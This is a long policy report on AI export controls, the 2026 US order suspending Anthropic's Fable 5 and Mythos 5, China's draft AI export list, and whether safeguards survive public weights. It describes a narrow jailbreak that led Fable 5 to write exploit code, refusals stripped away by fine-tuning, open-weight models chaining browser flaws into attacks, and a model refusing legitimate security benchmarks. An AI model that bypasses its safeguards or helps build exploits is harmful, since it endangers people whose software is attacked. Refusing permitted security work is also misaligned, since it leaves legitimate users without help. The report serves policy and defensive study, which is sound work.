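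The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on their future chip purchases. Models that Chinese companies release early in 2027 will therefore provide little evidence of whether the rule works.

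### Have the chip controls kept China behind?

By the figures from 80,000 Hours, China's sixteenfold shortage of AI computing power should put its models 13 months behind, about twice the actual lag. In the formula for this lag, each doubling of the gap in computing power adds the same amount of time. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so as a rough estimate, further controls that halved China's computing power would add a quarter of 13 months, or a little over three months.

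It isn't clear how much of the sixteenfold gap comes from the controls. American companies would have more chips anyway, because they have far more money. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the controls have halved the computing power China would otherwise have, they have added about three months to its lag, and if they have cut it to a quarter, about six and a half months.

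80,000 Hours, which argues for tighter controls, says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. If complete enforcement left China with only its own chips, and the gap eventually grew from 16-fold to 50-fold, the formula would add about five months. This calculation is crude because it assumes that Chinese developers gain nothing from having to economise. DeepSeek is known for getting a lot out of few chips, and scarcity probably encouraged that.

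DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is weak evidence that the controls had failed, though Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others took it as proof. China still had a lot of American hardware. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the limits, and others smuggled in better chips. In March US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over the alleged illegal transfer of about $2.5 billion worth of technology. A lag of six months is therefore the result of leaky controls, and is little guide to what stricter ones could do.

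There is some direct evidence that enforcement matters. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export the chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Part of that trade may have moved to other countries or been replaced by renting, so China's total computing power probably fell by much less.

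Critics worry that export controls push China to develop its own chips, and the controls do give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. But Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200s even after Washington had allowed them, so it evidently wants substitutes with or without the controls. Substitutes are also hard to produce in quantity. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, proposed instead to sell China more Nvidia chips so that its developers would stay dependent on American technology, which would also have greatly benefited Nvidia.

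On balance, the chip controls have probably given the United States a few extra months. That matters when the whole lag is about six months, but the extra time mainly benefits American developers. It helps defenders only if they use it to fix weaknesses, and an open-weight release ends it for everyone at once.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the release.

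On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

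News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026) says he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in News Times, 2026) says he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on that kind of risk. Both can be true if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic also said the letter lacked specific details.

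A report by Amazon researchers triggered the American order to Anthropic. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Those models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order does not restrict. If Anthropic is right, the order did not prevent anyone from getting the abilities described in Amazon's report.

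The government had a broader reason to worry, though. Because the two models are the same underneath, only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Amazon's technique was far narrower, but officials had to judge within days whether more serious jailbreaks would follow. They also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

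#### The legal basis

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to specific Chinese customers but had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for these controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

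Mayer Brown thinks the concern about military intelligence has some factual basis, given what the public knows of the models' abilities, but finds several weaknesses in the way Commerce used these powers:

- The regulations cover technology that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't say which item that was.
- People used the models remotely and never received the weights. In three advisory opinions since 2009, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. A bill to give it power over remote access passed the House in January, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.
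- The military intelligence provision is about particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce's later withdrawal of the order doesn't settle whether it was lawful. The November chip rule avoids the remote-access problem because it requires a licence for the chips sent to a data centre, and physical chips are clearly exports.

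#### The return of the models

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 because he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

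On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

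The order did give the government bargaining power. Anthropic had worked with the government voluntarily for nearly two years, but after the order it made commitments under the threat of losing its foreign customers. The order seems to have achieved little else, though it may have accidentally slowed distillation a little. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 of the 37 days between its release and Kimi K3's. If Moonshot trained on Fable 5's outputs, as US agencies allege, it had only about 18 days to collect them.

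### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies would be barred from exporting 6 of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17.

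The restricted group includes the core technology of leading large models. That means the weights, but also unpublished source code, architecture designs and training methods. A model falls under the restriction if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- **Training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP.** ChinaTalk notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number. No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached it, and the largest would need about five times as much compute.
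- **At least two trillion parameters (weights).** Four Chinese models passed this mark, including Kimi K3. It suits Chinese developers' models better than the compute threshold does, because many of these models are very large but use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps training compute low.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** The ranking can be for overall performance, but also for a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model. The draft names no official ranking, so the ministry would have a lot of discretion.

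The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reports that the size and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat such data as a separate ground for restriction, so on their reading a model could need a licence even if it wasn't trained on important data. The export ban covers some tools for writing malicious code and models trained on the more sensitive "core data".

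Whether a transfer counts as an export depends on how the model reaches foreign users.

| What a Chinese developer does with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through a website, app or online interface | Exempt |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign company to run | An export that needs a licence |
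| Releases the model as open source | Simpler procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Exempt |

The Chinese approach is almost the reverse of the American order, which restricted remote use of models whose weights never left the developer or its hosts. In one respect, the Chinese approach makes more sense for controlling misuse, because it is strictest where the developer gives up control of the weights. Easier licensing for open-source releases could undo most of this advantage, because those releases spread a capability to the most people. Whether it does depends largely on whether the ministry would really grant those licences automatically or would refuse them for a model with dangerous skills.

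#### Registration and what followed the consultation

The announcement's registration requirement applied immediately. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register before they sell the technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers deals already under way. Through registration, the ministry learns who will receive the technology and for what purpose, but registration isn't a licence.

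ChinaTalk sees the rule on foreign owners as a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but China reversed the deal after a security review. Under the new rules, a company that moved abroad before being sold would still be subject to Beijing's control.

It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting weights online. The form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, also describes the scope of registration as unsettled.

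The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Ding and Anderson still called the proposal a draft, and as of early December the ministry doesn't appear to have issued a final list. Registration therefore continues, and the licence requirements and bans are still proposals.

Developers have reacted to the draft in different ways. Alibaba kept back the weights of its newest flagship, and several companies released models with weaker hacking skills. ChinaTalk pointed out that the draft also gives developers a reason to release weights sooner, because it exempts those that are already public. During the consultation, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the two-trillion threshold. That is consistent with ChinaTalk's point, but Moonshot releases new models every few months anyway.

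### Security, commerce and politics

Both governments say they want to prevent misuse. China's Commerce Ministry mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and said most AI technologies would remain free to export. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, call the revision a routine update by a country that now exports advanced technology as well as importing it. The security argument is serious because open-weight models give hackers a tool that nobody can switch off.

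Commercial interests overlap with security concerns. The Chinese draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, where the risk of cyberattack hardly explains the restrictions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that Beijing is looking for new sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. The American chip rule makes an exception for companies based in the United States, so a Malaysian data centre needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can get by filing reports. American companies may be easier for Washington to supervise, but the exception also helps them win business.

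Politics may also have influenced the June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security reported speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out. No public evidence proves this, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. But because Commerce published neither the order nor the evidence, outsiders could not easily rule out a political motive. There were similar questions about the November chip rule, which came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. A former Biden official attributed the rule to that controversy.

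Some of the harm fell on people neither government was worried about. Axios reported that the June order had weakened the cyber defences of American allies. When Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government. Defenders abroad therefore waited longest for the model best suited to finding flaws in their software. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI.

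China's draft creates similar uncertainty for foreign companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Indian businesses, for example, may lose access to future versions but can keep using the weights they already downloaded (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

That difference could work against the purpose of the American controls. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to prefer a downloaded model next time, even a weaker one, because no government can take it away. If enough customers reason this way, controls on closed models will increase demand for the open-weight models that spread capabilities furthest.

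### What the two regimes have in common

The American and Chinese governments define an export differently, but both can use their controls to find out who is receiving an important model or chip and to stop the transfer. The controls also make developers more accountable to their own governments. Anthropic has to report malicious activity to the US government, which can reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks its promise. A Chinese exporter has to declare the recipient and intended use to the Ministry of Commerce, and would also need the ministry's permission if the draft rules pass unchanged.

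Neither regime makes the government answer to foreigners. Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national, yet he sent it privately to one company and didn't have to justify it to the people who lost access. Legion LegalTech could at least challenge it in an American court. Beijing invited comments on its draft, but a foreign company that depends on Chinese weights couldn't veto the final version and would have no guarantee of an explanation if the ministry refused a licence.

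The information also stays with the government that collects it. A foreign agency protecting its country's power grid from hackers who use one of these models would want to know who has received the weights and what misuse the developer has seen. China's registration forms cover the first question, and Anthropic's reports to Washington cover the second for its own models. Neither regime requires the government to share this information, even when another country is the likely target.

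## Can safeguards survive once model weights are public?

Governments can restrict who receives chips and model weights. But once a developer has posted its weights online, monitoring, filtering and bans no longer reach the downloaded copies, and the only safeguards left are those in the weights. The developer also cannot repair the safeguards in those copies later. The filter that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's report covered every user at once. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, Anthropic could have published a corrected version, but attackers would have kept the old one.

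Refusal training stays with the weights, but it is weak protection because it changes how a model responds much more than what the model can do. The model learns chemistry and programming from an enormous amount of text. The developer then uses a much smaller amount of training to make it decline certain requests, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the effect of such late training a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps.

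Anyone who has the weights can undo the developer's last round of training by training the model a little more, which is called fine-tuning. Businesses fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as adapting them to company documents, and even that can accidentally weaken safeguards. An attacker may not need to do any fine-tuning. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the guardrails deliberately removed.

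Losing safeguards matters more as models improve. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared the dangerous abilities of models with and without their safeguards, using two model families that ranged from half a billion to 405 billion weights. The difference grew with model size. A small model can't do much damage even if it never refuses, so its safeguards have little to hold back.

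### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

Some open-weight models rarely refuse requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both medical and military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

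Hackers on Russian-language forums have discussed ways around GLM-5.2's refusals, so the model does refuse some requests. SaferAI's tasks evidently didn't trigger these refusals. AISI also reported that safeguards barely interfered with its hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was slightly more favourable and called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". These results may differ simply because the tests did, since a model can refuse a blunt request for a weapon and still help with a task that reads like a training exercise.

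The comparison with Opus 4.7 reflects refusals more than ability. SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, but the hacking estimate must rest on evidence other than the benchmark, because Opus 4.7 refused to take it and so has no usable score. A security professional checking an employer's network would probably meet the same refusals from Opus 4.7, and might well choose GLM-5.2 for that reason.

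SaferAI's Henry Papadatos made the wider point that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that always helps can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually refuses.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text, but for the others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

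The filter worked in two stages. The team used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched all the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks and were kept. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, then checked the rest. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had caught. This removed about 8% of the main training data, which must have included a lot of harmless biology.

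The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge, reading ability or common sense.

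The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text it had filtered out. This took about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within several hundred steps, while the filtered models resisted the whole attack.

This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker could still get past it. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training material, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and a truly dangerous dataset would take rarer expertise. But if one group paid for such a dataset and shared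 the retrained model, everyone else would get it free.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so an AI agent that can search the web could look up some of what it never learned. The researchers reply that an attacker with a search tool could read the same pages without the model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is weaker for a long procedure, which a model can explain and adapt.

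The models were also small and not competitive even for their size, so the study can't show whether a model hundreds of times larger would work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

#### Why hacking is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. A model needs specialised facts to answer hard questions about viruses, but it can be abusive without them. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to push into bad behaviour.

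Hacking uses some specific facts, such as how known attacks work, but much of it is skill at reading and writing code. If a developer removed all the training data that teaches this skill, it could no longer sell the model as a programming assistant.

Moonshot filtered both the training text and the reinforcement learning practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express. If the scores Moonshot reported on its own hacking test are simple success rates, these precautions doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded about four times in five.

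Developers also can't filter out software flaws that become public after training ends. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working attack after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Removing old knowledge does more good in biology, because a weapon based on it remains dangerous even as the field changes.

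### Training weights to resist tampering

Another approach leaves the dangerous material in the training data but trains the model to make the knowledge hard to recover. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects and is meant to leave them unchanged on others. The model should then be unable to use the knowledge, even if someone has removed its refusals.

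To measure how well a safeguard resists removal, researchers fine-tune the protected model, test it at intervals, and record how many training steps it takes for the dangerous knowledge to return. A defence that lasts 500 steps is better than one that lasts 50 against the same attack. But the count depends on the attacker's data and settings, so a good result shows only that the safeguard withstood the attacks the researchers tried, and a more skilled attacker may need fewer steps.

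Several of these methods did badly when other people tested them. TAR trains a model against simulated tampering, but two later studies found that it resisted real fine-tuning poorly and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not change the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

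Circuit breaking helped with the main weakness of filtering. Models with both protections failed to answer questions about dangerous biology even when given a passage containing the answer. The combination did best overall, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data to confuse an attacker's model, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

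Based on these 2025 results, tamper resistance can make misuse slower and more expensive, and it may stop people who give up easily. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, its developer shouldn't release the weights on the assumption that the safeguards will hold.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can instead assume that attackers will defeat the safeguards, and measure how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system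 to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used the results to judge whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to the "High" danger level in its safety framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached High, and the company released it.

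This is the most informative of the three approaches because it tests the model an attacker would end up with. OpenAI also has better training tools than almost any attacker, so most people would get less out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The main weakness is that the test only covers the methods available when it was run. People will have these weights for years, and better training methods and better software for running agents could make the same weights more dangerous.

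The result was reassuring partly because gpt-oss was not very strong. OpenAI later rated its GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for hacking, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as that model on AISI's narrow tasks. If Z.ai had applied OpenAI's standard in June 2026, GLM-5.2 would probably have failed it.

### What developers did in late 2026

Chinese developers became more cautious in the second half of 2026, partly under pressure from Beijing, which proposed a ban on exporting some hacking tools. They also had evidence of misuse. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

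| Model | Precaution | What anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (August) | Security reviews, warnings to affected organisations and a two-week delay | The weights, with strong hacking skills |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Removed hacking-related training data | The weights, with somewhat weaker hacking skills |
| Tencent's Hy4 (November) | Reduced hacking functions | The weights, with weaker hacking skills by Tencent's account |
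| Alibaba's newest flagship Qwen | Reduced hacking skills and withheld the weights | Not the full model |

Z.ai delayed releasing its weights and publicly gave safety as the reason. An analyst quoted by the journalists Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing so. Alongside the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai can enforce that restriction on its own service, but not on a copy of the model running elsewhere.

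OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that this alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's failure in July to exploit flaws in Chrome's V8 component.

Anthropic's later tests of GLM-5.3 itself undercut that argument. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the same part of Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found unknown flaws in a browser engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a victim's computer. On this evidence, an open-weight model has come close to Mythos Preview at both finding and exploiting flaws, so a match is more likely than the July tests suggested. GLM-5.3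 is still well behind the newer Mythos 5, which completed 247 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3.

Anthropic also found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of the model's normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter controls on Chinese developers, so independent confirmation would be useful. But the finding is consistent with nearly everything else known about refusal training. Z.ai's two weeks probably helped the maintainers it warned much more than they strengthened the safeguards in the weights.

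Moonshot's and Tencent's precautions should last longer, because someone who downloads either model would have to teach it the missing skills rather than just uncover them. It is uncertain how much is missing, because Moonshot reported its own scores and Ding and Anderson give no measurement for Hy4. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing such data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but imperfect.

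Of the four companies, only Alibaba can still monitor the full version of its model, ban users or withdraw it, but its customers go without the benefits of having the weights.

### What people gain from open weights

Those benefits are considerable. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A business can adapt the model to its work and rely on it for years, because no supplier can change it, retire it or cut off access, which Fable 5's customers lost in June 2026. Hosting companies can compete to run the same model, which helps keep prices down.

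Researchers also need access to model weights. AISI, which warns about the risks of open-weight models, uses them in some of its safety work. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how a model that lacks knowledge differs from one that refuses to share it. This is very hard to study through a company's chat service.

Most of these benefits come from ordinary abilities. The hospital needs a model that can summarise medical notes, and loses little if the model knows nothing about making viruses more infectious. A developer may therefore be able to remove much of the biological danger and keep most of the value. The danger from hacking is harder to remove because defenders want the same skills as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little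 attention, but each hacking skill it removes makes its model slightly worse at that job.

### How much does one release add?

The harm that a model release adds, called its marginal risk, depends on what attackers could already do without it. If an equally capable model is already available, releasing another adds little risk. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was one way to estimate marginal risk.

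How much Kimi K3 helps an attacker depends on which other models the attacker can use. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, six more than GLM-5.2, while leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 therefore added capability only for attackers limited to open-weight models, not for those who could already use a leading US model for an attack. Most criminals probably fall between these groups, since they can sometimes bypass a closed model's safeguards but risk losing their accounts. The later steps need more specialist knowledge, so six extra steps could matter a lot or very little.

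Small additions also accumulate. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to what attackers can do, the total grows to about 2.6 times its starting level, yet every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date would show this growth. A fixed danger level, such as OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, also helps because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

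Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, the company could release a model far better at hacking than any other open-weight model and still meet that aim. A stricter standard would compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with other open-weight models, since a user banned from closed services can still get those.

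### Deciding when there is no way back

Because a company can't take back a release, waiting can be valuable when it might reveal something important. Suppose that a month's delay would cost users $10 million in lost benefits, but has a 1% chance of revealing a danger that would have caused $2 billion of damage. The delay saves $20 million on average, which is more than it costs. Now suppose that another developer is about to release a similar model, and 80% of the damage would happen anyway. The delay then saves only $4 million, which is less than it costs, so the company should release the model without waiting.

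These figures are invented, and real ones are very hard to estimate, but the example shows why companies can disagree in good faith about the same model. Competition can also distort the decision. If every developer expects the others to publish, each can conclude that holding back is pointless, even though most of the damage would be prevented if they all waited. The developer also gains customers and attention from a release, while people outside the company bear most of the harm.

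*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers widen access to a model in tiers, and only as testing shows that it is safe, regardless of ideology or commercial pressure. To decide whether to release the weights, a developer needs to test the model after a capable attacker has modified it and given it search tools. The developer also has to allow for attack methods improving in later years, since it can't recall the weights once they are public.

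A decision to release a model's weights must also take into account whether people can fix the software flaws the model can exploit. Z.ai's list averaged nine flaws per project. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and two weeks gives them very little time to check nine reports, write the fixes and get users to install them before anyone can download a model that may find the same flaws.

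## Who should get a new capability first, and what can they do with the head start?

A delay like Z.ai's two weeks does lasting good only if people use it to repair something. Suppose a company's software contains 300 flaws that attackers could exploit with a new model, and its engineers can repair two a day. If attackers get the model 120 days later and the engineers spend that time on repairs, only 60 flaws will be left to exploit. If the engineers spend it on other work, all 300 will be left, and the delay will only have postponed the danger by four months.

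### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls such a period an adaptation buffer. Her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* argues that, because of the falling costs Pilz and colleagues describe, a government trying to stop a dangerous capability from spreading has to control more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Its controls therefore become more intrusive. Toner would rather governments and companies watch the frontier closely enough to notice when such a capability first appears, then use the time before it becomes widely available to strengthen their defences.

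Most people learn about a new capability after part of the head start has passed. Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its first internal use, but defenders had access for some of that time, since Anthropic says many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had proposed a broader framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability without changing how far it spreads. Society can try to prevent a harmful use, the initial harm it causes, or the wider damage that can follow. If criminals might use AI to shut down a hospital's computers, the police can deter them (avoidance), the hospital can fix the flaws in its software (defence), and it can keep backups so that it can go on treating patients (remedy). Society has to assess the risks,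 choose responses and carry them out, then start again as capabilities change. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience".

The staged-access programmes of 2026 were mostly about defence, particularly finding and repairing software flaws. Other measures, such as multi-factor authentication and thorough logging, help even against flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic recommends them because they don't depend on a particular repair arriving in time.

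### Who got early access

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic said the latter build or maintain critical software, which is too vague a criterion for deciding who should get access. It gave a clearer criterion when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

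The partners had few reporting duties. They would share information with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published the first one after 45.

OpenAI let people apply through its programme Trusted Access for Cyber, which became part of Daybreak, a larger initiative it launched in May. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update. Since October they have also needed a physical security key. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that companies fill in a form, prove that they are real businesses and wait for a decision. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that the company had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September.

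Anthropic moved to a similar system on 6 October, with three tiers and an application form. Glasswing's members are moving to the most restricted tier. The table combines the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with OpenAI's for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main test | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and a description of the security work | Fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malicious software |
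| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing, such as accreditation or certified staff | Help with authorised break-in tests and exploits, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | An in-depth review together with the US government | Help with testing critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users |
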